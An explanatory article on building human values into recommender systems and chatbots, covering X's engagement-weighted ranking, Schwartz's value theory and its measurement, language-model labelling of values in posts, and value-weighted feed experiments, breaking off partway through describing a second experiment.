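# Human values in personalised AI systems: modelling, influence, consent and oversight

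## Recommender systems, engagement and what social scientists mean by values

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. Social networks, news sites, music and video services and online shops all use them. A search engine responds to a query, whereas a recommender can show users something they did not know to ask for, such as news of an event that has just happened. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues at universities and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, makes this distinction. Chatbots raise a related issue, since their answers to open questions also mention some things and leave out others.

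Most recommenders rely on engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Some researchers now try to add a model of human values from social psychology. They estimate how strongly each post conveys each value, then order the feed, or shape a chatbot's answer, to fit what the user considers important. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, for example, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ordered people's own Twitter/X feeds by the values those people considered important.

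In a recommender system, "values" can refer to the values a user holds, the values a post expresses, or the values designers choose for the system to promote. These can easily differ. For example, a user who cares deeply about tolerance may scroll through posts that mostly celebrate dominance, on a platform whose designers wanted to promote well-being.

### How a feed comes about

Commercial recommenders differ in detail, but most share a basic design, which the 2022 preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes from the experience of engineers at large platforms. Each starts with an inventory of items to recommend. A news organisation recommends its own articles, a music service gets its items from publishers, and a social network takes whatever its users post. The values a feed conveys are hardest to influence on a social network, because no editor reviews the posts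 beforehand.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open example. In January 2026 it released the code and architecture of its "For You" feed, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported, and it updated the release in May. According to the documentation by X (2026), the system first fetches the user's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some of them from those accounts. To find others, one neural network turns the user's history into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), a companion network does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose vectors match the user's most closely. It measures closeness with the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results.

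Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked. For each remaining post, a transformer (the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots) predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying, reposting and lingering over the post, and also muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

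Score = Σ (weight of action *i* × probability of action *i*)

The system gives positive weights to actions such as likes and reposts, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts posts by final score and keeps the highest. A last filter removes spam, violent material and posts that have since been deleted.

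The choice of weights can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A, with a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01, scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B, with a like probability of 0.04 and a reply probability of 0.03, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. B ranks first, even though about 100 in a thousand similar users would like A and only 40 would like B. The order would flip if the designer set the reply weight below 3. It would also flip if the reply weight stayed at 10 and blocks had a weight of −20, provided that one viewer in a hundred would block the author of B and nobody would block the author of A. B's score would then fall to 0.14.

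X's documentation shows whether each weight is positive or negative but gives no numbers. An earlier release gave more detail. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports figures that a former Facebook data scientist found in a 2023 explanatory file. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author for 75. If these figures are right, one expected reply was worth 54 expected likes. X has since replaced that system and says that its model now learns relevance entirely from users' engagement, without hand-made features. The model can estimate how likely a reply is, but people still decide how much a reply should count, either by setting the weights themselves or by choosing the target of a procedure that tunes them.

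### What a click is evidence of

A preference is a liking for one item or outcome over another. In recommender models, the word has the narrower meaning of a number or vector that the system estimates from behaviour. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, group or issue. A value is a broad goal, such as security or tolerance, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, adds that values matter more than attitudes to how people see themselves, and that people cite values as reasons for what they do. Someone who considers security important may support stricter border controls (an attitude) and pick a police documentary over a comedy (a preference), though neither is certain to follow from the value.

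One attitude can also draw on several values. In *Basic Human Values*, an overview of his theory, Shalom Schwartz reports answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3. They filled in a scale of values and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave high priority to pleasure or to tolerance and concern for all people tended to agree, while those who gave high priority to tradition or conformity tended to disagree.

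Engagement lies further from values than attitudes do, and it is doubtful evidence even of preferences. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out more, or watch an addictive video out of temptation. They do not dismiss engagement altogether. An explicit like is better evidence than a click that the user valued the item, and they want a recommender to count each signal only so far as it bears on value. ("Value" in their sense is the worth of an item to the user, which is a different matter from the broad goals that psychologists study.)

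*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) offers a psychological explanation for the gap. It argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so an algorithm trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would endorse on reflection. Economists and computer scientists have built the same idea into formal models. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they actually want, and a platform that wants to maximise their utility (the benefit they get) can observe only their engagement. Users in this model may spend long sessions on the platform and gain very little, and a series of changes may raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. More engagement sometimes does make users happier, depending on the direction in which the content changes,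 but the platform cannot tell from engagement data alone whether users are happier.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) distinguishes an item's enrichment from its temptation, neither of which a recommender can observe directly. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses theory and simulation to show that optimising for engagement can substantially reduce users' utility, and that a system can recover much of this loss by placing some high-risk, high-reward items alongside popular ones, with little effect on short-term engagement. Such models show that the gap between engagement and benefit can be large, but they do not measure it on any actual platform.

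*Recommendation and Temptation* lists several methods from earlier research that should improve estimates of what a user prefers: asking users about individual items, tracking whether they come back, and giving extra weight to deliberate signals such as a "show me less of this" button. But these methods still measure preferences for items rather than the values behind them. A user who sincerely wants more cooking videos may care about pleasure, family tradition or feeding other people well, and the request looks the same in each case.

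### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most research on value-based feeds needs a fixed list of values and usually takes it from Schwartz's theory, which Steinert describes as the most widely used account of values in psychology. The 1992 version defines values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Schwartz (2022) adds that values are beliefs with feelings attached, that people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people, and that each person ranks them in order of importance. This order distinguishes one person from another, since nearly everyone attaches some importance to both security and pleasure.

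Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Several of the ten combined different concerns. Security, for instance, covered both personal safety and the stability of society. A single security score hides a difference found in a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, where concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not.

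Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, therefore divided the list more finely, into 19 values. They looked for values whose definitions contained more than one goal, and checked possible splits against earlier data, including statistical maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries.

| Value in the 1992 theory | Goal | Values in the refined theory |
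|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Security–personal, security–societal |
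| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

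The value of face means protecting one's public image, and it borders both security and power. The original definition of tradition did not include humility, but some of the questions meant to measure tradition also measured humility.

The team tested the refined list on 6,059 people in ten countries with a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents say how similar they are to a series of imagined people. The team could distinguish the 19 values in the responses. The participants were recruited by convenience sampling, and nearly two-thirds were university students. Such samples are acceptable for testing the structure of a theory but not for comparing countries.

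Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. They fall into four groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. The closer two values are on the circle, the more easily a single act can serve both. Tradition lies next to conformity because following custom and meeting other people's expectations both involve deference. Stimulation lies far from tradition because seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs. People still pursue opposing values, through different acts at different times.

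Neighbouring values on this circle blend into each other, and Schwartz called the borders between his original ten arbitrary. A researcher can therefore use all 19 values, merge them back into ten, or use only the four groups. A designer has the same choice when building a value profile, which is a list of numbers giving the relative importance of each value to one person.

The circle can be tested against data. If a behaviour correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step in both directions around the circle. In a laboratory game that Schwartz reports, 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Cooperating meant giving up a little of their own possible gain so that the other person received the most. Cooperation correlated most positively with benevolence (0.38) and most negatively with power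 (−0.37), and the correlations for the remaining values followed roughly the expected order. Among participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in each of the other rating groups.

These figures also show why it is hard to infer values from behaviour. A correlation of 0.38 means that benevolence accounts for about 14% of the variation in cooperation. People's choices depended on the balance between two competing values, and more than a third of the participants in each of the other groups also cooperated, so an observer who saw only the choice could not have inferred the values behind it. Clicking on a post takes far less thought than giving away money, and according to Schwartz, values seldom enter awareness in everyday decisions unless those decisions set one cherished value against another. Thousands of clicks surely carry more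 information than one, but researchers have to test whether they are enough to recover a person's priorities.

Schwartz's theory describes what people prioritise, not what they ought to value. Dominance and tolerance both have places on the circle, and a respondent who puts power first has not answered wrongly. A designer who decides that a feed should promote universalism is making a moral or political choice that the psychology does not justify. Stray and colleagues compiled their list of values for a different purpose, to identify aims that recommenders might serve, such as privacy, accountability and civic engagement. They drew on earlier compilations and a workshop with about 40 participants, almost all based in the United States, and did not claim that the list was universal.

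### Other theories of values

Schwartz built on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. In Rokeach's 1973 survey, people rank 18 "terminal" values (desirable end states such as self-respect) and then 18 "instrumental" values (ways of behaving such as courage). Steinert notes that Rokeach assumed each value must rank above or below every other, whereas Schwartz allows two values to be equally important to a person.

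Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, traces moral judgements to a few intuitive concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It deals with what people consider right and wrong, so it largely leaves out goals such as pleasure and excitement, which Schwartz counts as values.

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures along dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism and how far people accept unequal power. Research that Steinert cites suggests that values vary more between individuals within a society than between societies, so a country's score is a poor guide to any one resident's values.

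Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preferred Schwartz's theory for ranking a feed mainly because its circle of values shows which ones conflict. A ranking has limited space near the top, so promoting some values means pushing others down. Alexandria, an earlier library of values for feeds, drew on six value systems but did not record which values conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues regard Moral Foundations Theory as another possible basis and intend their method to work with any value system that covers the main differences between people.

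Most of the work remains after choosing a usable list of values. A system has to model values, which means measuring them in a person, detecting them in a post and using both to produce a ranking or an answer. It may also change the values of the people it serves. Values shift with circumstances, as when Finnish students briefly gave more weight to security after the attacks of 11 September, and a daily feed is one of those circumstances. This modelling and influence also raise the questions of who gives consent and who oversees the system.

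## Measuring values in people and in posts

### Scoring the questionnaire

Researchers who work with Schwartz's theory usually measure a person's values with some version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes imagined people of the respondent's gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one of the 57 items in the refined version: "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). They never have to say outright that they want power or wealth, because researchers infer their values from the people they claim to resemble, as *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* explains.

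Three items measure each of the 19 values. To score a value, a researcher averages the three answers and subtracts the respondent's mean over the whole questionnaire. Suppose a woman's 57 answers average 4.2. She answers the Tradition items with 5, 4 and 6, which average 5.0, and the Stimulation items with 3, 4 and 2, which average 3.0. Her centred scores are +0.8 for Tradition and −1.2 for Stimulation.

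Subtracting the mean keeps her values in the same order, but it matters when comparing her with other people, because some respondents give nearly everything a 5 or a 6. For a man whose answers average 5.4, the same three Tradition answers produce a score of −0.4, so tradition matters less to him than his other values do on average. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* centred its data for this reason. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so a value profile built this way gives relative priorities and cannot show that someone cares a great deal about everything.

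A score for a single value can be unreliable because it rests on only three answers. Psychologists check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 the more closely the answers to its items go together. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alpha ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature. On the usual assumptions, an alpha of 0.59 means that about two-fifths of the variation in humility scores is noise. Broader scales are more reliable because they pool more items. In a Polish study, *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, alpha lay between 0.81 and 0.90 for the four groups of values. A user's score for a single narrow value is therefore less trustworthy than the score for a whole group, and a designer who wants a detailed profile has to accept less reliable scores.

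### Evidence across cultures, and its critics

Schwartz tested the 1992 theory on 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, using an older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate values directly as guiding principles in their lives. He developed the portraits partly because many people, unlike students and teachers, are not used to such abstract questions. Later samples have been broader. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version of the PVQ to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured the 19 values and the four groups consistently. A review of cross-cultural measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found that the PVQ performed better than the other instruments for Schwartz's values, with high internal consistency in South African, Austrian and Chinese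 samples and moderate consistency in Israel and Germany.

Answers can be internally consistent within each country without being comparable between countries, and much of the statistical criticism concerns this problem. Researchers check comparability by testing for three levels of "measurement invariance". At the configural level, the same items group into the same values in every country. At the metric level, a given difference in the underlying value produces the same difference in answers in every country. At the scalar level, people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers wherever they live. Differences between national averages can be read as differences in values only if the scalar level holds.

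*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that several analyses of the 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. These seven values reached metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so comparisons of national averages may not be meaningful.

Schwartz and his colleagues have a reasonable answer to the merging of values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) quotes their comparison of the value circle to the continuum of colours, in which the borders are arbitrary. Merging would be worse for the theory if the values were opposites. The 57-item version also has more items for each value than the short one could. The problem with averages is harder to dismiss, but it matters less for a personalised feed, which needs the order of values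 within one person. It would matter if a company gave new users their country's average profile as a default.

Other critics doubt that any fixed list can be complete. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, accept that there is evidence that all people share some fundamental values, but they also cite research in which new technologies create new values. In their own fieldwork, firefighters in Costa Rica held very different values from those in Catalonia. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital started from the four standard values of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added others as they talked, such as pain control and cost efficiency. Osman and d'Inverno conclude that designers should collect values from the people concerned.

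Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend the fixed list on practical grounds. Another research team has catalogued more than 200,000 values, rights and duties, too many for any ranking system to handle. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that most specific values can count as special cases of those on Schwartz's list. Pain control, for example, might come under caring. This works well enough for sorting posts, where a rough match is better than none, but less well where people agree on the broad value and disagree about what it requires.

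### Inferring values from writing and behaviour

Few social network users will answer 57 questions before they see their feed, so researchers have tried to estimate values from what people have already written. Word counting is the simplest method. In 2020, Ponizovskiy and colleagues published the Personal Values Dictionary, which assigns more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's values. They drew on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. A program counts how often a person uses the words listed for each value, and the relative frequencies serve as that person's profile. The method is easy to run and inspect, but it cannot distinguish someone who defends tradition from someone who complains about it.

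Epstein and colleagues describe two projects that used trained classifiers, which process whole sentences, on posts from Reddit, a network of discussion forums. Van der Meer and colleagues (2023) trained a model on two existing datasets, one of everyday scenarios and one of arguments, and ran it on 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users to profile each user's values. Differences between two users' profiles were associated with how much they disagreed. Borenstein and colleagues (2024) also estimated whether a post supports or opposes a value. They found strong opposition to conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of monarchy, and a correlation between expressions of tradition and how conservative American states are.

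These patterns are plausible and suggest that the estimates contain real information about groups. They do not show how closely an individual user's profile matches the answers that user would give on the PVQ, which is the accuracy a personalised feed needs. People also write for an audience, and increasingly with help from language models. When Shahid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite comments from threads about homophobia and Islamophobia, the rewrites expressed more benevolence and universalism and less of the conservation values, so a profile based on such comments would partly reflect the model rather than the user.

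IBM sold inference of this kind as a service, Personality Insights, until 2021. It estimated personality traits, needs and five values from a person's emails, posts or other writing. These values were Schwartz's four groups with hedonism separated out, so its profiles were much coarser than those from the refined questionnaire.

Behaviour such as clicks and purchases is harder still to interpret, as the weak link between values and cooperation in Schwartz's laboratory game suggested. In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) examined whether the suggestions of ordinary book recommenders reflect readers' values. Doting used the Personal Values Dictionary to build value profiles of readers from their Goodreads reviews and of books from their descriptions. The recommenders had no information about values, yet there was a weak but positive match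 between the books they suggested and the readers' profiles, so behaviour evidently carries some information about values.

Giving the recommender the readers' value profiles as an extra input improved the match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the match was measured against those same profiles. Reviews also mix the reader's values with the book's. Someone who writes about the loyalty and sacrifice in a war novel may be describing values that the book expresses, but the dictionary will count them as the reader's own.

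### A formal model of values

All of these methods end in a list of scores. A high score for fairness shows that a person cares about fairness but not what he or she would count as fair. Osman and d'Inverno set out to represent this missing part in a form that a computer can use. They define a value taxonomy as a triple:

V = (N, E, I)

N is a set of nodes. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are properties, which are conditions that a program can check. E is a set of links, each running from a more general node to a more specific one, with properties only at the bottom. A node may have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" can make both social justice and equality more specific. I assigns nodes an importance, which in the examples ranges from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1.

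Their running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. The checkable property for this compares a member's offers with their requests. A second community consisted of volunteers and the older people they supported. The same property would have judged the older people unfair, although the community existed to help them. This community understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers, so its property measures how unequally the tasks are divided. Both communities could give fairness the same high score on a questionnaire and still reach opposite judgements about a member who asks for help every week and never volunteers.

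The importance of a general node must equal an average of the importance of the nodes directly below it. If fairness has an importance of 0.6 and one of the two nodes below it has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. This rule lets a program fill in missing numbers and detect inconsistent ones. Schwartz similarly averages specific values to score a broader one. Importance can also vary with context. The community supporting older people sets the give-and-take property to 0 and the even-division property to 0.9, leaving the rest of the structure unchanged for others to use.

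With properties and their importance in hand, Osman and d'Inverno can calculate how well some behaviour fits a value:

Alignment = (1/n) × Σ (importance of property *p* × degree to which the behaviour satisfies *p*)

Here n is the number of properties. In their example, give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. The highest possible score here is 0.75 rather than 1, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. Scores from communities with different priorities are therefore not directly comparable.

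The model also records which person or group holds a value, and it has a separate notation for what one party believes about another's values. This distinction is useful for a recommender because the profile a platform computes for a user is an estimate of that user's values and can differ from them.

To apply this approach to a feed, someone would have to state what tolerance means there, perhaps that at most one post in twenty insults a religious or ethnic group. Most value-based feeds skip this step and have a language model interpret a one-line definition. Engineers using the formal model still have to write the properties, and Osman and d'Inverno leave to future research how a system should learn how important each property is in a new context.

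### How far readers agree about a post

Because a questionnaire can't measure the values expressed in a post, the standard has to come from readers' judgements. Epstein and colleagues collected the largest set of such judgements described here. In May 2024 they recruited 281 American users of X through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and used a browser extension to download 265,442 posts from the users' feeds. They removed duplicates and posts that were private, unsafe or hard to understand. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to roughly screen the rest as a first step, so that they could include enough posts expressing the rarer values.

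A second group of 1,079 people then rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. A typical post had six raters. The raters first took a short training course and had to pass a test. For each post, they started with broad categories, such as outcomes for oneself or for others, and went on to the narrower values in a category only if they had marked that category as present. The result was a score from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values.

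Even trained raters disagreed a great deal about which values a post expressed. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater saw concern for all people in it and none saw tradition, but they differed widely on humility, perhaps because some took the post as a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly. In a story about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one rater saw gratitude and dependability and another saw success, though neither had misread the post.

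To measure how much raters agreed, the team ranked the 19 values by each rater's scores for a post and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of raters. The correlation is 1 when two raters put the values in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated, and it averaged 0.201.

That figure probably understates the agreement. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0, and changing one score by a point can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two raters each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined and the analysis excludes the pair. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using these correlations to compare methods, not to judge the quality of a single method.

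| What the team compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, off the shelf | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model with personal calibration | 0.334 |

Without fine-tuning (further training on examples), GPT-4o's labels matched a person's ratings less well than a random other person's ratings did. Fine-tuning it on the average ratings of the 600 posts on which raters had agreed most made its labels match a person's ratings about as well as the average ratings of eight or more people did.

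A model of this type still gives a post the same label for every reader, although part of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between readers. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, dominance and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, the measurements of the person and the post that a value-based feed combines are not fully independent.

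Personal calibration is meant to capture these differences with 25 questions. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, a total of 570 post-value pairs. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, reduced their disagreements to 25 patterns that explained 86% of the variation. The team turned the pair that most strongly represented each pattern into a question, such as how far a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects pleasure. Every rater in the main study answered these questions. For each value, a separate random forest, a type of statistical model, then predicted that person's rating of a new post from the 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's labels.

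Calibration raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. The gain was larger for men and for Republicans, so labels based on consensus may fit these groups less well. But the test held out posts rather than people, so the training data could include each rater's judgements of other posts. It therefore doesn't show how well 25 answers would work for someone who has just joined a platform. The questions also omit several values, including humility, which was among the values raters disagreed on most.

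### Two verdicts on language-model labels

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o on posts from the same dataset. They took roughly 4,500 posts with at least four raters each and measured how far the model's score for each value was from the average human score. The mean error was 0.95 points on the scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.07 when they measured each rater against the average of the others. By this test, an off-the-shelf model judges a post better than the typical person does, although it does worse than the typical person by the other test.

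Much of the difference comes from the comparison target. Suppose four people rate a post's humility as 0, 0, 6 and 6. A model that answers 3 has zero error against their average, even though its answer is 3 points from every individual rating. Each person's rating is 4 points from the average of the other three. Averaging smooths out individual readings, so middling answers do well against it. Epstein and colleagues found a milder version of this effect among humans, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.201 with one another and 0.260 with the consensus.

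The choice of metric also matters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues labelled 212,663 posts for a later experiment and found that each value was absent from most of them, although 94.4% expressed at least one. When 0 is so often the right answer, a low average error is easy to achieve. The appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Whose Values?* gives the average human rating for each value in posts where GPT-4o's first screening had not flagged that value. Across the 19 values, these ratings average about 0.72. A program that always answered 0 would have an error equal to the average rating, so about 0.72 in these cases and more in the flagged ones. Its overall error would very likely be below the single rater's 1.07 and could even be below the model's 0.95. Beating a human rater on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model can read values. Rank correlation does not reward always answering 0,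 because it depends on putting the values of a post in the right order.

Metric and target cannot explain the whole difference, since the fine-tuned model beat single raters on both tests. Its error against the consensus was 0.763, compared with 1.113 for a human rater. The prompts may explain the rest. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of the values, two posts they had coded by hand, and any images and link descriptions in a post. They also told it to count a value only where the post supports it. For their first screening, Epstein and colleagues told a model to count a value whether the post supported or opposed it, so a post mocking religious customs could score high on tradition. If they used similar wording for their off-the-shelf baseline, some of its disagreement with people could come from the instructions. Neither team tested both prompts on the same measure, so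 the size of this effect is unknown.

The two results are compatible because a language model can come close to the average reader's view of a post and still predict a particular reader's view poorly. Newer models may track the average better than GPT-4o did, but when readers disagree about a post, a model that gives it the same label for everyone cannot match all of them.

The quality of the labels also varies by value. Posts that the first screening had flagged for concern for nature received an average human rating of 3.08 for that value, against 0.47 for the other posts, so the model's flags were consistent with people's judgments. For dominance, the averages were 0.47 and 0.37. For humility, they were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A system that ranks posts by these labels can therefore promote posts expressing concern for nature much more reliably than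 posts expressing humility.

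## Ranking a feed by values

In the 1990s Batya Friedman and colleagues proposed value-sensitive design, in which designers consider human values when they create a technical system. It defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition is broader than Schwartz's and covers privacy and accuracy as well as tradition and tolerance.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* applies this approach to feeds. It lists 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. A post can express some of them, such as care or tolerance. Others, such as privacy and accountability, are properties of the whole system, and reordering posts will not make a platform more accountable. The values also conflict. If a network lets people say anything, others may feel threatened. If it infers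 from someone's behaviour that they may be ill, it could offer useful early information but would intrude on their privacy.

The survey also describes how a large company might build a value into its product, using the example of a news service whose designers want readers to see several political perspectives. The team first looks for unintended effects, since people sometimes react against opposing views. To create a metric, it asks human raters to judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from different sides, then trains a model to predict their judgements. The team compares possible designs, builds one and tests it on a small group of users. If engagement drops, people in the company negotiate over whether the gain in diversity is worth the loss. After the launch, the team limits how much later changes may reduce diversity and keeps monitoring the results. This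 process starts after someone has chosen the value to promote, and the survey treats how to choose it as an open problem.

Companies already use some evidence besides engagement. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction, and editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each story for importance and public service value. Few users answer surveys, so platforms commonly train a model to predict how the rest would answer. Neither these signals nor topic labels show which values an item expresses. A post about football may invite friends to watch a match together, which serves connection, or just report the score.

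### The formula

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rank posts by the values themselves. GPT-4o labels every post for each of the 19 values, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user has 19 value weights between −1 and 1. A positive weight promotes posts that express the value, a negative weight demotes them, and a weight of 0 ignores the value. The score of a post is the dot product of the two lists:

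Score = w · v = Σ (weight of value *k* × the post's label for value *k*)

The system sorts posts from highest to lowest score and leaves tied posts in their engagement-feed order. The formula uses the same arithmetic as X's ranking but applies the weights to value expression instead of predicted actions.

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and dominance −1, and leaves the other sixteen values at 0.

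| Post | Caring label | Achievement label | Dominance label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The feed shows A, then C, then B. A weather forecast that expresses none of the three values would score 0 and appear between C and B.

If the user raises the weight for achievement to 1, C scores 6 and moves above A, while B rises to 2 and overtakes the weather forecast. The user still has the strongest possible setting against dominance, but B's achievement label outweighs it. With linear weights, enough of a wanted value can make up for an unwanted one, so a user cannot veto a value. The formula also cannot handle conditions, such as wanting to see caring and the stability of society only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept these limits because linear weights are easy to interpret and common in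 industry.

Adding up the labels also favours posts that express several wanted values. With equal weights, a post that expresses three of them weakly, scoring 2 on each, ties with a post that scores the maximum of 6 on only one. Someone who wants a few intensely caring posts may therefore get many that are mildly caring, responsible and tolerant.

The weights can come from a questionnaire, from sliders or from past behaviour. The team tested the first two, in separate experiments.

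### Two tests of recognition

Asking people whether they like their new feed would be a poor test. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites a study in which users were more satisfied with a recommender when it had controls, even though the controls had random effects. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore used a blind comparison. Participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and had to say which was which. Someone who saw no difference would guess correctly about half the time.

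The first experiment, in March 2025, had 141 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific from across the political spectrum. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's "For You" feed, and participants filled in the 57-item PVQ. Each then compared two feeds four times, once for each of their four highest-ranked values that appeared in the collected posts. Each time, the system took a fresh pool of about 270 posts, gave that value a weight of 1 and all others 0, and showed the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in X's order. The participant read a definition of the value and chose the feed with more content reflecting it.

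Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of 564 comparisons. About 37% of them got all four of their comparisons right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the definitions, labels and ranking together produce a visible difference. It does not show that a feed suits the person as a whole, because participants knew which single value to look for.

The recognition rate varied a lot between values. People recognised a feed ranked by caring in 89.7% of cases, by achievement in 86.7%, by independence of action in 62.0% and by interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) in only 47.1%. Some values had very few comparisons, with 17 for interpersonal conformity and four for dominance. People recognised feeds ranked by humility in 86.7% of 15 comparisons, which is surprising because readers disagree so much about humility in individual posts. Perhaps a page of 20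 posts gives a clearer impression than any one of them, but 15 comparisons are too few to tell.

Values in the openness-to-change group were harder to recognise on average (67.6%) than those in the self-transcendence group (86.1%). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are easier to explain to newcomers, and that X's own ranking may already favour openness to change, in which case re-ranking the feed by a value such as novelty would change little.

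In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves. They all saw 19 sliders but could move one, two, three, four, five or all 19 of them, depending on their group. They watched their feed change as they moved the sliders. Afterwards they made four blind comparisons, each with new posts, between X's order and the order their settings produced.

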